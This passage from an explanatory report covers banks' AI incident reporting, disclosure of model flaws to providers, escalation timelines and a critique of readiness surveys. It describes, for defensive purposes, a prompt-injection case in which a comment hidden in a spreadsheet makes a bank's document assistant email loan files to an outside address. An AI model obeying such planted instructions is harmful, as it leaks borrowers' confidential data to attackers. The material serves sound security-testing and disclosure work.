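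Turning the assistant off is less likely to need a report. The FCA excludes temporary, controlled interruptions that go to plan, though its examples are routine changes and system updates rather than emergency precautions. If the shutdown stalls lending for a week because staff no longer know how to process applications by hand, the bank may have to report that disruption.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposed single entry point for incident reports that institutions now make separately under DORA, the GDPR and other laws. This may eventually reduce paperwork for EU banks, but it isn't yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed, but only on their negotiating position. Until the law changes, a bank needs a list of its reporting deadlines and someone on duty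 at night who can classify an incident.

### When the bank's own testers find a flaw

Banks also discover flaws themselves. Suppose a bank's testers find that a comment hidden in a spreadsheet makes its document assistant email loan files to an outside address. If the cause is the bank's own search function or email settings, the bank can fix it without telling the provider. If the model itself obeys the comment, other customers are probably exposed too, and the provider needs to know.

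Testers should get permission before they start. A public safe harbour may not be enough, because the bank's contract could forbid tests that the public policy allows. Some public policies, such as Anthropic's, also exclude adversarial testing of models. If the contract has no testing clause, the bank should ask for permission in writing and name the accounts, dates and kinds of attack. A bank that rents the model through a cloud service should ask both the cloud company and the model provider. Testers should also use a separate account, so that a suspension for apparent misuse wouldn't also take down the live assistant.

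The evidence may contain customers' data. The safest approach is to rebuild the attack with an invented borrower and account number, check that it still works, and report how often it does. Covering names with black boxes is risky because the file often retains the text underneath, along with comments and earlier versions. Some flaws, such as a mix-up between two customers' sessions, appear only with real data. For these, the bank can send the session identifier and the time, warn the provider that its logs of that session contain personal data, and keep the original evidence under restricted access in case it has to report an incident.

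The bank can send the report to its account team at the provider or through the provider's public channel. The account team knows the bank and is bound by the contract's confidentiality terms, but its members may be salespeople who don't know how to reach the triage staff. The public channel reaches the right specialists and usually gives the bank a dated reference number. But it may come with confidentiality terms like Anthropic's, which the bank can't accept because it can't promise to keep a serious flaw from its supervisor.

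It is usually best to use both the account team and the security channel. The bank first gets the provider's agreement that the contract's confidentiality terms apply and that it may inform its supervisor and other affected institutions. It then files the report through the security channel and gives the account team the reference number. If the same attack works on several companies' models, FLARE-AI can prepare one report for all of them. The bank should also decide in advance whether employees who find flaws at work may claim bounties. Otherwise, a tester could personally accept a provider's confidentiality terms without the bank knowing.

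Other banks may use the same model for the same job. FS-ISAC asks its members to share threat intelligence through its platforms, and to work with peers and suppliers to find vulnerabilities and test remedies before disclosure. As with a provider's early warning, the first message should contain only the protective step, such as "Stop assistants that read outside spreadsheets from emailing unknown addresses." The bank can give the details to a few institutions that agree to help test a fix. This is especially useful to a small bank with no testers of its own.

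If the provider doesn't answer, a bank can do more than an independent researcher, because it has a contract with the provider and a financial supervisor. The intervals below are suggestions for a serious flaw, and a bank should shorten them if it sees signs of an attack.

| Days without a proper answer | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Resends the report and asks the account manager to find out who has it |
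| 10 | Sends formal notice under the contract to a named executive |
| 15 | Asks CERT/CC or a national CSIRT to contact the provider |
| 30 | Discusses the flaw with its supervisor and decides whether to keep using the model for this task |

The bank shouldn't wait for any of these steps before protecting itself. It controls the assistant's email function and can turn it off on the day its testers find the flaw. Publishing the attack is seldom in the bank's interest, because attackers could then use it against the bank and its competitors. If publication becomes necessary, a coordinator is better placed to choose the date.

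### How ready banks are

Surveys suggest that many banks would struggle with these procedures, but headlines about the most widely quoted figure are misleading. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026, at institutions ranging from community banks with under $1 billion in assets to large ones with more than $50 billion. In one question, respondents chose which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for.

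Regulatory reporting of AI failures came first with 37.83%, followed by "kill-switch protocols" (procedures for shutting a model down) with 34.35%. The other respondents chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks. The first two figures total 72%. Crosman (2026) used that total in a headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, as the share of banks without these capabilities. Wolters Kluwer (2026) likewise described the 34% in its press release as people saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

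The question can't support either statement. Respondents had to name a weakest area even if their bank was good at all four, and someone whose bank had no kill switch might have chosen reporting instead. If everyone had answered at random, about half would have picked reporting or shutdown. The actual figure was 72%, which is decent evidence that these are common weak points but doesn't show how many banks lack either. The survey also counted people rather than banks, and several respondents could work for the same bank.

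Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software and services to banks, so it has a commercial interest in the result, which may have influenced which questions it asked and how it described the answers. Among the less quoted findings, about 35% of respondents said that continuing to monitor an AI vendor was harder than dealing with its security, transparency or bias. When asked which AI tools that support decisions posed the greatest operational or compliance risk, 28% chose tools that process documents, compared with 21% for generative AI assistants. Many banks may therefore be worried about tools like the document assistant in these examples.

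Other surveys with similar sponsors reached similar conclusions. IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Governance* (2026) reported a study by SAS, a software company, in which only 18% of banks had comprehensive control processes for AI. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) described research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft in which governance lagged behind adoption. Grant Thornton's *Banks are scaling AI. They aren’t governing it fast enough* (2026) surveyed 950 executives and found that banks were more likely than any other industry to say that their AI controls were untested. Grant Thornton sells advice on such controls. Bankers may also be more candid about untested controls than other executives because they are used to supervisors asking about them.

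None of these surveys measured how long a bank takes to act on a notice. An exercise would measure this, and the FSB's June 2026 text encourages institutions to include AI-related cyber scenarios in their exercises. A bank could send its staff a mock notice on a Friday afternoon about a model that one of its vendors uses, then time how long they take to find every affected product, turn off the risky functions and draft a report to the supervisor. If they took several days to find the vendor's product, the bank would know which part of its inventory to fix first.
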